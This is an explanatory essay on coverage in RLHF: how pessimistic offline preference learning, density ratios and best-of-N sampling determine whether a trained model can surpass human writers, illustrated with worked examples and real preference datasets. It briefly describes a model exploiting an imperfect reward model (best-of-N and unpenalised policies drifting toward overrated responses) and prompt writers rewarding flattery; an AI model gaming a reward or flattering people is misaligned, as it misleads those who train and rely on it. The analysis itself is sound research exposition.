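# Coverage in RLHF: what models sample, what humans can write and what humans can judge

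## Preference data, coverage and the argument that RLHF cannot exceed humans

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question. From many thousands of these choices, a program learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the system then learns to give answers that the program scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and it is now one of several stages in training large language models.

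Theorists have proved that, roughly, cautious versions of RLHF produce a model that does nearly as well as any alternative the data "covers", meaning any model whose typical answers appear often enough in the data. Whether human ability limits this guarantee depends on which part of the data humans supplied.

### How RLHF works, in order

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The pretrained model can continue a text but often fails to answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, completes a sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with mentions of a governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, along with scraps of web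 page text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for the remaining steps, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate. OpenAI then fine-tuned its pretrained model GPT-3 on the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, to predict the demonstrators' words.

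The contractors then ranked model responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors could produce many comparisons quickly. Most of the responses came from models that had just been trained on the demonstrations, and some came from models further along in training.

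In RLHF, a policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The sampling policy is whatever generated the responses that people compared. For InstructGPT, it was a mixture of OpenAI's own models, and the contractors who ranked the responses had not written them.

From the rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

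P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Lambert points out that the scores are relative in another way too, because the preferred response may itself be wrong, only less so than the other.

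The formula leaves room for noisy judges, which is just as well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence. Two people who each lean towards A with 73 per cent probability, and who choose independently, agree only about 61 per cent of the time.)

In the last step, policy optimisation, the model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty kept the model from drifting far from where it started. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula for the ideal result of this trade-off. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(R/β),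 where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A rare response therefore becomes more likely than a common one when its lead in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was. If β = 0.1 and a response starts out a thousand times less likely than its rival, it needs a lead of 0.69. Under Bradley–Terry, people would prefer a response with that lead only two times in three.

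So a fairly mild preference can turn an occasional answer into the usual one. The effect on InstructGPT was large enough that the contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time.

### Three jobs for people

Apart from the text used in pretraining, humans contribute demonstrations, prompts and judgements of responses to this process. At OpenAI the same team of contractors did some of each, although most of the prompts came from customers using the company's models. That overlap may be one reason people confuse the three jobs, but each affects the data differently. Demonstrations shape the model that will later produce the responses, prompts determine which questions it is given, and judgements determine which of its answers count as good.

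Lambert reports that models now write most demonstrations, because the stronger ones produce better answers at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human judgements have remained more valuable, and leading laboratories still treat them as a competitive advantage. People also still write many of the prompts. It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery.

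An evaluator judges responses and a demonstrator produces demonstrations, though the same person may do both. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. If that is right, an evaluator can usefully rank answers that they could not have written as a demonstrator. But the intuition is about typical tasks and may not hold for the hardest ones.

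### Learning from a fixed record

Ideally, a person would judge every new response as the model learned. This rarely happens because it costs too much, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023), so developers collect a stored set of prompts, responses and preferences and train on that. Learning from data that the learner cannot add to is called offline learning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into an offline form, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, and an online form, in which developers gather new comparisons during training.

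Some options appear only a few times in a fixed record, and so few results can mislead a learner. Suppose a log covers two slot machines. Machine A paid out on 700 of 1,000 plays, and machine B paid out on all four of its plays. B's true payout rate is one half, so it had a 1 in 16 chance of paying out four times in a row. A learner that picks the machine with the higher average will choose B, even though A is better.

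The problem gets worse with more options. If a thousand machines like B were each played four times, about 62 would have a perfect record by luck alone, and a prompt has far more than a thousand possible responses.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means putting a margin of error around each average and choosing the option with the highest lower limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes it for this sort of problem. A common formula for a 95 per cent margin after n plays is √(ln 40 / 2n), which gives 0.04 for A and 0.68 for B. A's lower limit is then 0.66 and B's is 0.32, so the pessimistic choice is A. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) presents the same idea as a penalty on options that seldom appear in the record. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times an option appears.

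Pessimism limits how much the learner can lose by passing over a better option. The learner picks the option with the highest lower limit, so if the margins are valid, the true value of its choice is at least the lower limit of any rival. The learner therefore loses at most the difference between the rival's true value and the rival's lower limit. This difference is under 0.09 for machine A, which has a thousand plays, but for a rival with four plays it can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

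This result puts a lower bound on how good the chosen option is but no upper bound, so the chosen option may turn out better than the rival. The learner can be compared with the best of the well-recorded options, even if the record is mediocre on average. However, a pessimistic learner will pass over an excellent machine that has been tried only four times.

In RLHF, each possible response corresponds to a machine, and the record contains comparisons instead of payouts. The reward function, which scores responses, remains uncertain. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function consistent with the comparisons. The rival corresponds to the target policy, which the chosen policy is guaranteed to match or nearly match. Coverage is how well the compared responses determine the target policy's value, and it is poor when that policy relies on responses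 that the sampling policy rarely or never produced.

Coverage can therefore improve without the human judges getting better at judging or writing. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a theoretical study, considers what happens when developers collect new comparisons of responses from partly trained models. Those responses are closer to what the best policy would produce, so coverage of that policy should usually improve.

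### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument that RLHF is tied to human ability looks like this:

1. The guarantee reaches only target policies that the data covers.
2. The data covers only what humans can do.
3. So the guarantee reaches no better-than-human policy.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Premise 1 is a fair summary of the theorem, though the theorem's exact conditions need a more formal statement. The dispute is over premise 2.

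Even the argument's conclusion is weaker than the claim that RLHF cannot exceed humans. If performance were guaranteed only up to human level, training might still exceed it. Machine B might have been the better machine, in which case a less cautious learner would have found it.

Premise 2 is very nearly true in neighbouring fields, which makes it tempting. In imitation learning from human demonstrations, and in offline reinforcement learning on recordings of human behaviour, the data is a set of things people did. Che gives the example of self-driving cars, where the records come from human drivers, "limiting coverage to the behaviours demonstrated by humans", and concludes that a policy learned from them is not guaranteed to beat the best policy in the data. Someone who learned about coverage from examples like that, and then read that RLHF uses "human preference data", would apply the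 premise to RLHF without noticing.

(It is a little too strong even for driving. Jiang and Xie show that in tasks with many steps it can be enough, under suitable conditions, for the data to cover the separate situations and actions that a policy passes through. A policy that enters a junction as one driver did and leaves it as another did may then count as covered, though nobody ever drove that way.)

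In a comparison, humans choose between responses that already exist. Suppose a model asked for a proof gives, once in 50 attempts, an argument that none of the evaluators could have devised. That argument appears in the data at a rate of one in 50, and a target policy that always gives it is 50 times more likely to do so than the sampling policy was. The learner needs more data because of this ratio, but the ratio is finite. Whether the evaluators would recognise the argument as good affects the scores that the responses receive, but not which responses the data contains.

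Nobody seems to have published the three-line argument for RLHF, though some texts come close, so it is fairest to treat it as a natural inference and not attribute it to anyone. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) treats labels, rankings, demonstrations and curated text as a single human channel. It argues that a system which learns about its task only through that channel keeps a minimum error that no amount of data or computing power removes. This limit comes from noise, bias and the information lost when people put judgements into words or labels, not from coverage. The theorem also assumes much of its conclusion, since one of its conditions is that the best fit to the human signal differs from the best solution to the task. And because it measures error relative to perfect performance, a system could always have this error and still outperform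 every human.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a related but more concrete worry, that evaluators may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. This is a real way for human limits to enter RLHF, through what people can judge rather than what they can write.

The nearest thing to a correction addresses a related argument, that fine-tuning on demonstrations must be weak because it is imitation. Li and Liu reply that "imitation is not synonymous with weakness". The training formula raises the probability of whatever responses are in the dataset, so the result depends on where those responses come from. They can come from human writers, a stronger model, a search procedure or a filter that keeps only correct solutions. The same reply applies to comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula takes two responses and a choice between them, and has no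 term for who wrote either response. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about particular datasets, and settling it requires looking at how people made them.

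## Where humans appear in the formal guarantees

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues proved one of the more general guarantees for pessimistic RLHF. The guarantee has few enough assumptions that we can check whether each one requires anything of people.

### Data and labels

The theorem concerns a dataset of n comparisons, each made up of two trajectories, τ0 and τ1, and a label o. A trajectory is everything that happens in one attempt at a task, which for a language model means a prompt and a complete response. Trajectory τ0 is sampled from a distribution μ0, and τ1 from a distribution μ1. The label is 1 if the evaluator preferred τ1 and 0 otherwise.

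One assumption connects the labels to quality:

P(o = 1) = Φ(r*(τ1) − r*(τ0)).

Here r* is the reward function the learner is trying to discover, and Φ is any increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. If Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), this is the Bradley–Terry model.

This formula represents the human in the mathematics. Zhan and colleagues have a human expert in mind, but the guarantees would hold for any source of labels that follows the formula. Their only assumption about μ0 and μ1 is that the pairs are independent draws, so the two distributions could come from one language model at two temperatures, two different models, a search program or a group of professional writers.

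The theorem also requires that r* belong to the fixed class of reward functions the learner searches, and that every reward lie between 0 and some maximum, r_max. These conditions restrict the evaluator a little, because r* is the function behind the evaluator's choices. If no function in the class could express someone's preferences, the theorem would not apply to their labels. But a person who could not write any of the responses may still meet every condition.

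r* is the evaluator's reward. It is also the true reward only if people's choices reflect quality. Choices that don't reflect quality weaken the guarantee in a different way than poor coverage does.

### From labels to a policy

The algorithm first finds the reward function in the class that makes the observed labels most probable. The confidence set contains this function and every other one in the class that makes the labels almost as probable. These are roughly the functions that give approximately correct differences in reward between sampled responses, but they may differ greatly on responses that were never sampled.

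The last step applies pessimism as a max-min problem: the algorithm chooses the policy whose worst case over the confidence set is best. The quantity it works with is

(average reward of the policy) − (average reward of a reference distribution).

The subtraction is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a worst case over absolute scores would mean little. Zhan and colleagues recommend μ1 as the reference.

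They also note that the max-min step is computationally hard in general, and they suggest a penalty as a workable substitute. Companies do not solve the max-min problem either. Their RLHF relies on a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the theorem describes an idealised procedure related to the one they use.

### The coefficient and the theorem

The concentrability coefficient C measures how badly the confidence set could mislead the learner about a given target policy. For any candidate reward function r, let g = r* − r be its error. Then C is the largest value, over all candidates, of

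(average of g under the target − average of g under the reference) / √(average of (g(τ0) − g(τ1))² over the data).

(If this is never positive, C is zero.) The numerator is how much r understates the target's lead over the reference. The denominator is the typical size of r's errors on the pairs people compared. A large C means that some reward function could fit the data well and still be badly wrong about the target.

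The density ratio gives an upper limit on C. If no response is more than M times as likely under the target as under μ0, then the average of any squared error under the target is at most M times its average under μ0. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. With μ1 as the reference, these two facts give C ≤ √M.

Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

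value of target − value of learned policy ≤ √(c · C² · κ² · log(K/δ) / n).

The constant c is the same for every problem, and K is roughly the number of meaningfully different reward functions in the class. The factor κ is one divided by the smallest slope of Φ over the possible reward gaps. Where Φ is nearly flat, the evaluator almost always prefers the same response, and each further label adds very little information about how much better it is. Under Bradley–Terry, κ is about 22 if rewards range from 0 to 3, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. The formula squares κ, so it is no use for forecasting how many labels a company should buy, though it does show what that number depends on.

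Solving for n shows that the number of comparisons needed grows with C², so at worst it grows in proportion to the density ratio. If the target's most likely response becomes half as common in the data, the learner may need twice as many comparisons. A better algorithm cannot avoid this in general. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for some problems, every method loses at least on the order of √((M − 1)/n) once n is large.

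The learned policy also does at least as well as the reference distribution, because when the target is the reference itself, the numerator of the coefficient is zero for every candidate and so C is zero. With μ1 as the reference, the policy does at least as well as the average response from μ1.

In the driving example, data could cover a journey by covering its parts separately. Zhan and colleagues show that this is not enough when evaluators compare whole trajectories. Even if the reward is a sum over steps, there are problems where the data covers every step well but no number of comparisons guarantees a good policy. The relevant ratio is the one for complete responses, which can grow very quickly with response length.

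The paper also treats comparisons of single steps, which need no ratio for complete trajectories. The label in these comparisons depends on how much each step would be worth if the best possible policy took over afterwards. This is hard to judge, because the evaluator would have to foresee what that policy would do, but the evaluator still does not have to produce anything.

### The linear version

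Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already proved a similar result for a simpler kind of reward function. They describe each prompt-response pair by a list of d numbers, called features, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the learner has to find only the weights. For a language model, the features would typically come from the network with its last layer removed.

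The paper says that the responses are "sampled by executing existing models" and that a human labeller then ranks them. It calls r* the "ground-truth reward provided by a human".

Zhu and colleagues also show why pessimism matters. They construct a problem with four responses in which a learner that uses only its best estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. On the same problem, the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

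In this version, the data must cover the target's average features but need not include its actual responses. A response that nobody sampled can therefore count as covered if its features resemble a combination of those in the data. If every response has its own feature, this is no longer possible, and a chain of comparisons must link the responses so that the data can place them on one scale.

### Four responses

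To illustrate the coefficient, suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The demonstrators can write only A and B. A model produces all four, but seldom D. Each ratio in the table is for a policy that always gives the corresponding response.

| Response | True reward | Share of model samples | Density ratio | Share of human-written data | Density ratio |
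|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2 | 60% | 1.7 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 3.3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 18% | 5.6 | 0% | infinite |
| D | 4 | 2% | 50 | 0% | infinite |

The model's samples have an average reward of 1.72, which is below the demonstrators' best. Training on them can still be useful, because that average is only the lowest reward the guarantee allows.

If D appears in the data, it is the best response there. In 20 comparisons (40 responses), D has about a 55 per cent chance of appearing, and when it does, it usually appears only once or twice. One win over A is weak evidence that D is better, since a response only as good as A would win half the time. So the best response in the data can be far better than any the learner can justify choosing.

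The theorem's guarantee depends on the best covered policy, which in turn depends on how large a density ratio the dataset can support. With a limit of 1, the only permitted policy is the model itself, which averages 1.72. With a limit of 2, a policy can concentrate on the best half of the model's output, which raises the average to 2.44, already better than anything the demonstrators could write. With a limit of 5, the policy can keep only the best fifth, giving C 90 per cent of the time and D the other 10, for an average of 3.1. "Always D" scores 4 and needs a limit of 50.

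That limit means more comparisons are needed, but not unusually many. If both responses in each pair come from the model, about 39 in every 1,000 pairs compare D with a different response. An evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers D in about 35 of those. The evaluator's inability to write D does not affect either number.

(Real datasets rarely contain a thousand comparisons for one prompt, so it is better to think of the letters as kinds of response that recur across prompts, which the reward model must learn to recognise.)

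With human-written data, by contrast, the demonstrators' responses average 1.4, and the density ratio for "always D" is infinite. If the reward class allows any score for D, the confidence set includes functions that score D as worthless, so a pessimistic learner with enough data chooses B. This choice scores above the average of the data and matches the best demonstrator, but the theorem guarantees nothing better. For this dataset, the argument that coverage limits RLHF to human ability is correct.

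Suppose a fifth response, E, has a reward of 5, but neither the model nor the demonstrators ever produce it. Its density ratio is infinite in both datasets. If a model replaces the human writers, the data can cover only responses the model sometimes gives, so E remains uncovered.

The linear version allows one exception. Suppose the learner knew that reward was proportional to a single feature whose values run from 1 to 5 for responses A to E. Comparisons between A and B would then determine the proportion, and with it the rewards of D and E. For "always D" on the human-written data, C would be only 3.75, which is lower than the limit of √50, or about 7.1, for the model's samples. But this result depends entirely on the assumption. Comparisons of A and B can't show whether the pattern continues as far as D, so a learner that was wrong about this would have no warning.

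### Why best-of-N has a ratio of at most N

Best-of-N is a convenient target because its density ratio relative to the model it samples from is at most N, whatever does the scoring. The method samples N responses from the model and keeps the one that scores highest, so it can return a particular response only if that response is among the N samples. If the model gives that response with probability p each time, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N × p.

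*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit in its proofs. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the ratio when no two responses have the same score. The formula is a sum of N terms, each a product of probabilities and therefore at most one, so the ratio is at most N.

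In the example, the chance that 50 samples include D is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With a perfect scorer, best-of-50 would return D 64 per cent of the time and C almost all the rest of the time, for an average reward of 3.64. The density ratio for D is 0.64/0.02, or 32, which is below 50.

Getting D 99 per cent of the time would take 228 samples. This is close to a general rule that the number of samples needed is the density ratio times a logarithm of the permitted failure rate. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves a version of this rule for best-of-N with an exact scorer, and shows that coverage is both necessary and sufficient. Sriraman and Block add that, for some problems, any method that selects from a model's samples needs about as many samples as the density ratio, up to logarithmic factors, even with a perfect scorer.

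The limit can be used directly in the theorem of Zhan and colleagues. Suppose μ0 is a language model and the target is its best-of-N policy, scored by r*. Nobody could run this policy, since nobody has r*, but its density ratio is at most N, so C is at most √N. With enough comparisons, the theorem then guarantees that the learned policy does nearly as well as drawing N responses from the model and always picking the one that evaluators value most.

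### Guarantees built around best-of-N

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, explicitly target best-of-N policies, which they call rejection sampling. They train a reward model to predict people's choices while giving the lowest possible scores, relative to a reference policy, to the responses that best-of-N would select using that model. A response keeps a high score only if lowering the score would make the predictions less accurate.

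For a fixed base model and number of samples, the theorem guarantees that best-of-N with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward function in the class, provided that the data covers the policy that the other function produces. The class must contain the true reward r*, so the comparison includes best-of-N with a perfect scorer. The theorem also makes the standard assumptions that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and rewards are bounded. It further assumes an exact solution to the training problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

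(The coverage coefficient printed in the paper lacks the square root in Zhan and colleagues' definition. Taken literally, it would grow without limit as a candidate function approached r*, so the omission is presumably a slip.)

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with Pythia-1b, a small language model. Another language model judged the summaries against ones written by people. With 64 samples, best-of-N won 32.0 per cent of the time using an ordinary reward model and 39.2 per cent using the pessimistic one. The difference was much larger when they trained a policy by reinforcement learning without a penalty for drift, with win rates of 7.2 per cent using the ordinary reward model and 40.8 per cent using the pessimistic one.

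These results are good evidence that pessimism prevents a collapse, but they do not show a model outperforming human writers, since every win rate is below half. The theory does not fully explain the results. The last policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, whereas best-of-64 cannot exceed 4.2. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over a policy's own responses, so the typical ratio was something like e^114, a number with 50 digits. A limit based on density ratios is not useful for a policy that has moved so far, and the policy's quality must have come from the reward model generalising well.

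In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study best-of-N, and the target can be any policy that the base model covers. They take the reward model as given and assume that its typical error is ε on responses sampled from the base model. Humans do not appear in the set-up, though they may have helped to train the reward model.

Their measure of coverage is the density ratio averaged over the target's responses, which is 50 for "always D". They prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about ¼ × √(coverage) × ε, where ε is the reward model's error. For "always D", this is 1.8 times that error. The limit depends on how the base model samples and how accurate the reward model is, and more computing power can't lower it.

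Best-of-N comes close to this limit if the largest density ratio is moderate and N is well chosen. If N is too large, the method starts to find responses that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow as √N × ε. Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to responses that score below a threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. This caps the density ratio regardless of the number of samples, so drawing more samples cannot push the loss above the guaranteed level.

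In tests with Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems, pessimism helped mainly when the reward model was weak. With a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 per cent.

Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in accuracy on the same set of problems. In a simulation, they also measured how thin coverage affects estimates of a best-of-N policy's value made from recorded responses. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.05 wide for best-of-8 and 0.46 wide for best-of-256, because best-of-256 relies on responses that seldom appear in the record.

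Sriraman and Block dispute the verdict that best-of-N is flawed. They measure success by win rate, the chance of beating a response from the base model, and assume that the reward model orders most pairs of typical responses correctly. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate suits data made of comparisons, but a method can score well on it while missing rare, excellent responses. In the example, "always C" has a win rate of 89 per cent and "always D" has 99, and these figures would be the same if D were worth 400 instead of 4. Expected reward is therefore a more demanding test of how far a policy can improve on its data.

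Pessimism may not always be necessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study training with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference policy. Every policy that could be optimal under that penalty has a density ratio of at most e^(1/β), so the penalty already keeps the learner near the reference. They prove that the learner can use its best estimate without a pessimistic adjustment, though the guarantee has a much larger constant. At β = 0.1, the ratio can reach about 22,000, and the number of comparisons in their theorem includes a factor of more than a billion.

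The data must still cover the reference policy, typically the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the theorem doesn't require that a person could have written the responses.

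## Who wrote the responses in real preference datasets

The theorems put no condition on where responses come from, so premise 2, that the data covers only what humans can do, is true of some datasets and false of others. The usual name for such data, "human preference data", doesn't show who wrote the responses. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta trained a family of chat models, lists eight datasets under that heading, with 2.9 million comparisons in all. Language models produced both responses in at least 54 per cent of these comparisons, and people on internet forums wrote both in another 38 per cent.

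### Responses sampled from models

Meta itself collected the largest of the eight datasets, which has 1,418,091 comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote only the prompt, and two variants of Meta's model each wrote an answer. The annotator then chose the better answer and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale.

In separate work, Meta's annotators wrote demonstrations, but the company stopped after collecting 27,540. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples and found that a model trained on the demonstrations often gave answers competitive with the handwritten ones. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses.

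Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A higher temperature makes rare responses more common. In the earlier example with four responses, the model gave D, the best one, 2 per cent of the time. If temperature acted on whole responses, raising it from 1 to 1.5 would increase D's share to 5 per cent, and the density ratio for "always D" would fall from 50 to 20. (Real models apply the setting one token at a time, and it makes rare bad responses more common too.)

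The drawback of sampling from two variants is that each supplies only half the data. If k sources contribute equally, a response that only one of them gives is k times rarer in the mixture than in that source's own output. The density ratio therefore grows by a factor of k at most. Leaving that source out would make the ratio infinite, so a wide mixture is usually the better choice.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's dataset, which also consists of model responses. Crowdworkers held written conversations with models, most of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and at each turn picked one of two responses. About 86,000 comparisons used a model that had not yet learned from preferences, and 22,000 used models already trained with RLHF.

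A further 54,000 used best-of-N, usually with N = 16, scored by an earlier preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model). This can greatly improve coverage. If the scorer always scored D highest, best-of-16 would raise D's share of the responses from 2 per cent to 28 per cent, and the density ratio for "always D" would be 3.6.

Data like this can leave human writing uncovered. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on pairs of responses that people had written. One pair responded to a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the writer admitted not knowing. The worse one gave a confident account with several mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The preference models strongly favoured the worse response. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had trained only on machine-written samples. One example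 isn't enough to confirm that, since the models might also have favoured a fluent wrong answer written by a machine. But if the explanation is right, the gap in coverage was the opposite of the one that premise 2 describes.

More recent datasets draw on more models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released for anyone to use. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the responses come from 17 models, including one with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. Two different models answered each prompt.

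More than 6,400 people provided the judgements. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but could not use language models. These rules make the evaluators more reliable but don't affect how good the responses are.

*TaP* (2025) gets more variety by having 65 models answer every prompt. This gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, which is too many to label, so a program sorts the responses into five clusters by similarity and keeps one from each, leaving ten pairs. It always keeps GPT-4's response to guarantee at least one good one. An excellent answer may be kept if it is unlike the others and gets its own cluster, but it will probably be dropped if it closely resembles many mediocre ones. Selecting responses this way is effectively part of the sampling policy. *AIR* (2025),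 a study of how to build preference data, also takes its responses from models, using 17 with openly available weights.

### Responses written by people

Premise 2 is true of the forum datasets. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, supplied 1,038,480 of the comparisons in Meta's list. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, one version of this data, pairs a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same question. It includes at most ten pairs per question.

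The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The labels come from readers' votes. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset uses pairs in which the later comment scored higher. It uses only posts made before 2023, so chatbots can have written very few of the comments. Stanford contrasts this human writing with the machine-written responses in Anthropic's data and suggests that the two datasets complement each other.

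For these datasets, "what humans can do" means the best answer that anyone in a crowd wrote to each question, which is a higher limit than any one person could reach across all the questions. The Stanford dataset, for example, draws on up to 50 comments per post. If all 50 appeared equally often, a policy that always gave the best one would have a density ratio of 50, so the data would cover it, though thinly. That policy would answer cookery questions as well as the best cook in the thread and legal questions as well as the best lawyer.

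If people steer a robot arm by remote control and evaluators compare recordings of the results, the data covers only movements that people can get the arm to make. Premise 2 no longer holds if the recordings show the robot's own attempts instead, even with the same evaluators.

Archives of human replies come very close to satisfying premise 2. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained a model to answer hotel reviews. They selected 1,200 training examples from 500,000 TripAdvisor reviews, each with a reply from the hotel. Because each review had only one reply, they had GPT-4 write a second that customer service research predicts customers will dislike. For example, if a guest complained mainly about slow or inflexible procedures, GPT-4 wrote a reply with more apology and sympathy than explanation. A rule then labeled the hotel's reply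 as preferred, so no evaluator had to compare the two.

GPT-4 wrote about half the responses in this dataset, so premise 2 is not literally true here. But GPT-4 was told to write unsuitable replies, and these are always marked as the rejected response. The dataset therefore can't show that any reply is better than a manager's.

Wang and Ge recognise part of this problem, arguing that standard preference training keeps a model too close to human data that may itself be poor. Their method lets the model favour any reply that a manager is reasonably likely to give, without matching how often managers give each kind. A model trained this way could reply like the best managers nearly all the time, but it would still be limited to the kinds of reply that managers write, because the method estimates what is likely from managers' replies alone.

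### Mixtures of the two

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. The posters had also written short summaries of their own posts. Labellers compared some of these with summaries from models, and also compared model summaries with each other.

A list of the sources shows that 28,242 of the 64,709 comparisons behind the final reward model (44 per cent) paired a human summary with one from a model, so humans wrote 22 per cent of the responses. One reason Stiennon and colleagues included human summaries was to check whether the labellers' standards were shifting. A change in how often labellers preferred the human summaries to those of an unchanged model would be a sign of such a shift.

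The human summaries broaden the data's coverage while weakening it very little elsewhere. People wrote 22 per cent of the responses, so a summary that only models produce is 22 per cent rarer than it would be in purely machine-written data, and its density ratio rises by a factor of about 1.3. The data also covers some human summaries that no model would have produced. The model-written responses also included rare, high-scoring summaries, a few of which were the best of 512 samples.

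Llama 2's reward models also learned from a mixture. Meta started with the public datasets while it collected its own comparisons, then kept the public data because it did no apparent harm. A response is covered if any source in the mixture produces it often enough, so premise 2 fails whenever one source is a model that sometimes writes better responses than people do.

### What an edit adds

Choosing between two bad responses does little to show a model what a good one looks like. In 35 per cent of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a change for Meta's next family of models, Llama 3. Annotators still picked the better of two responses, each from a different model, but for some prompts they then edited the chosen response to improve it. This produced a ranking of three responses: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected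 one.

Annotators could either edit the text themselves or tell the model what to fix. In the second case, the model also wrote the improved response. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion to NVIDIA's preference dataset, some annotators write feedback on a response and others use that feedback to edit it.

Editing is harder than choosing between responses, since the editor must find a fault and repair it, but it is often much easier than writing the whole response. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The model gets all ten right in 2.8 per cent of its responses and exactly one wrong in another 12.1 per cent. If annotators edit every response and can repair one faulty step, even if they could not do the other nine themselves, the share of fully correct responses rises to 14.9 per cent. The density ratio for a policy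 that is always fully correct then falls from 35 to 6.7.

If the model always failed at one particular step, none of its samples would be fully correct, and the ratio would be infinite until somebody edited one. An edit can therefore add a response to the data that neither the model nor the editor could have produced alone. The editor's ability limits how much an edit adds, but not what was already covered, because the original responses stay in the data.

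Edits fit the theorems less well than ordinary comparisons. The theorems treat each label as a noisy choice, whereas an edited response is usually assumed to win because the annotator was trying to improve the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes the same assumption about users' everyday edits to a model's text. It also notes that users may fix only some of the faults, so the best response may still be far from the edited one. A model that imitates the edit will copy the remaining faults. A comparison records only that the edit is better than the original, which does not rule out a response better than both.

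### How evaluators change what remains in the data

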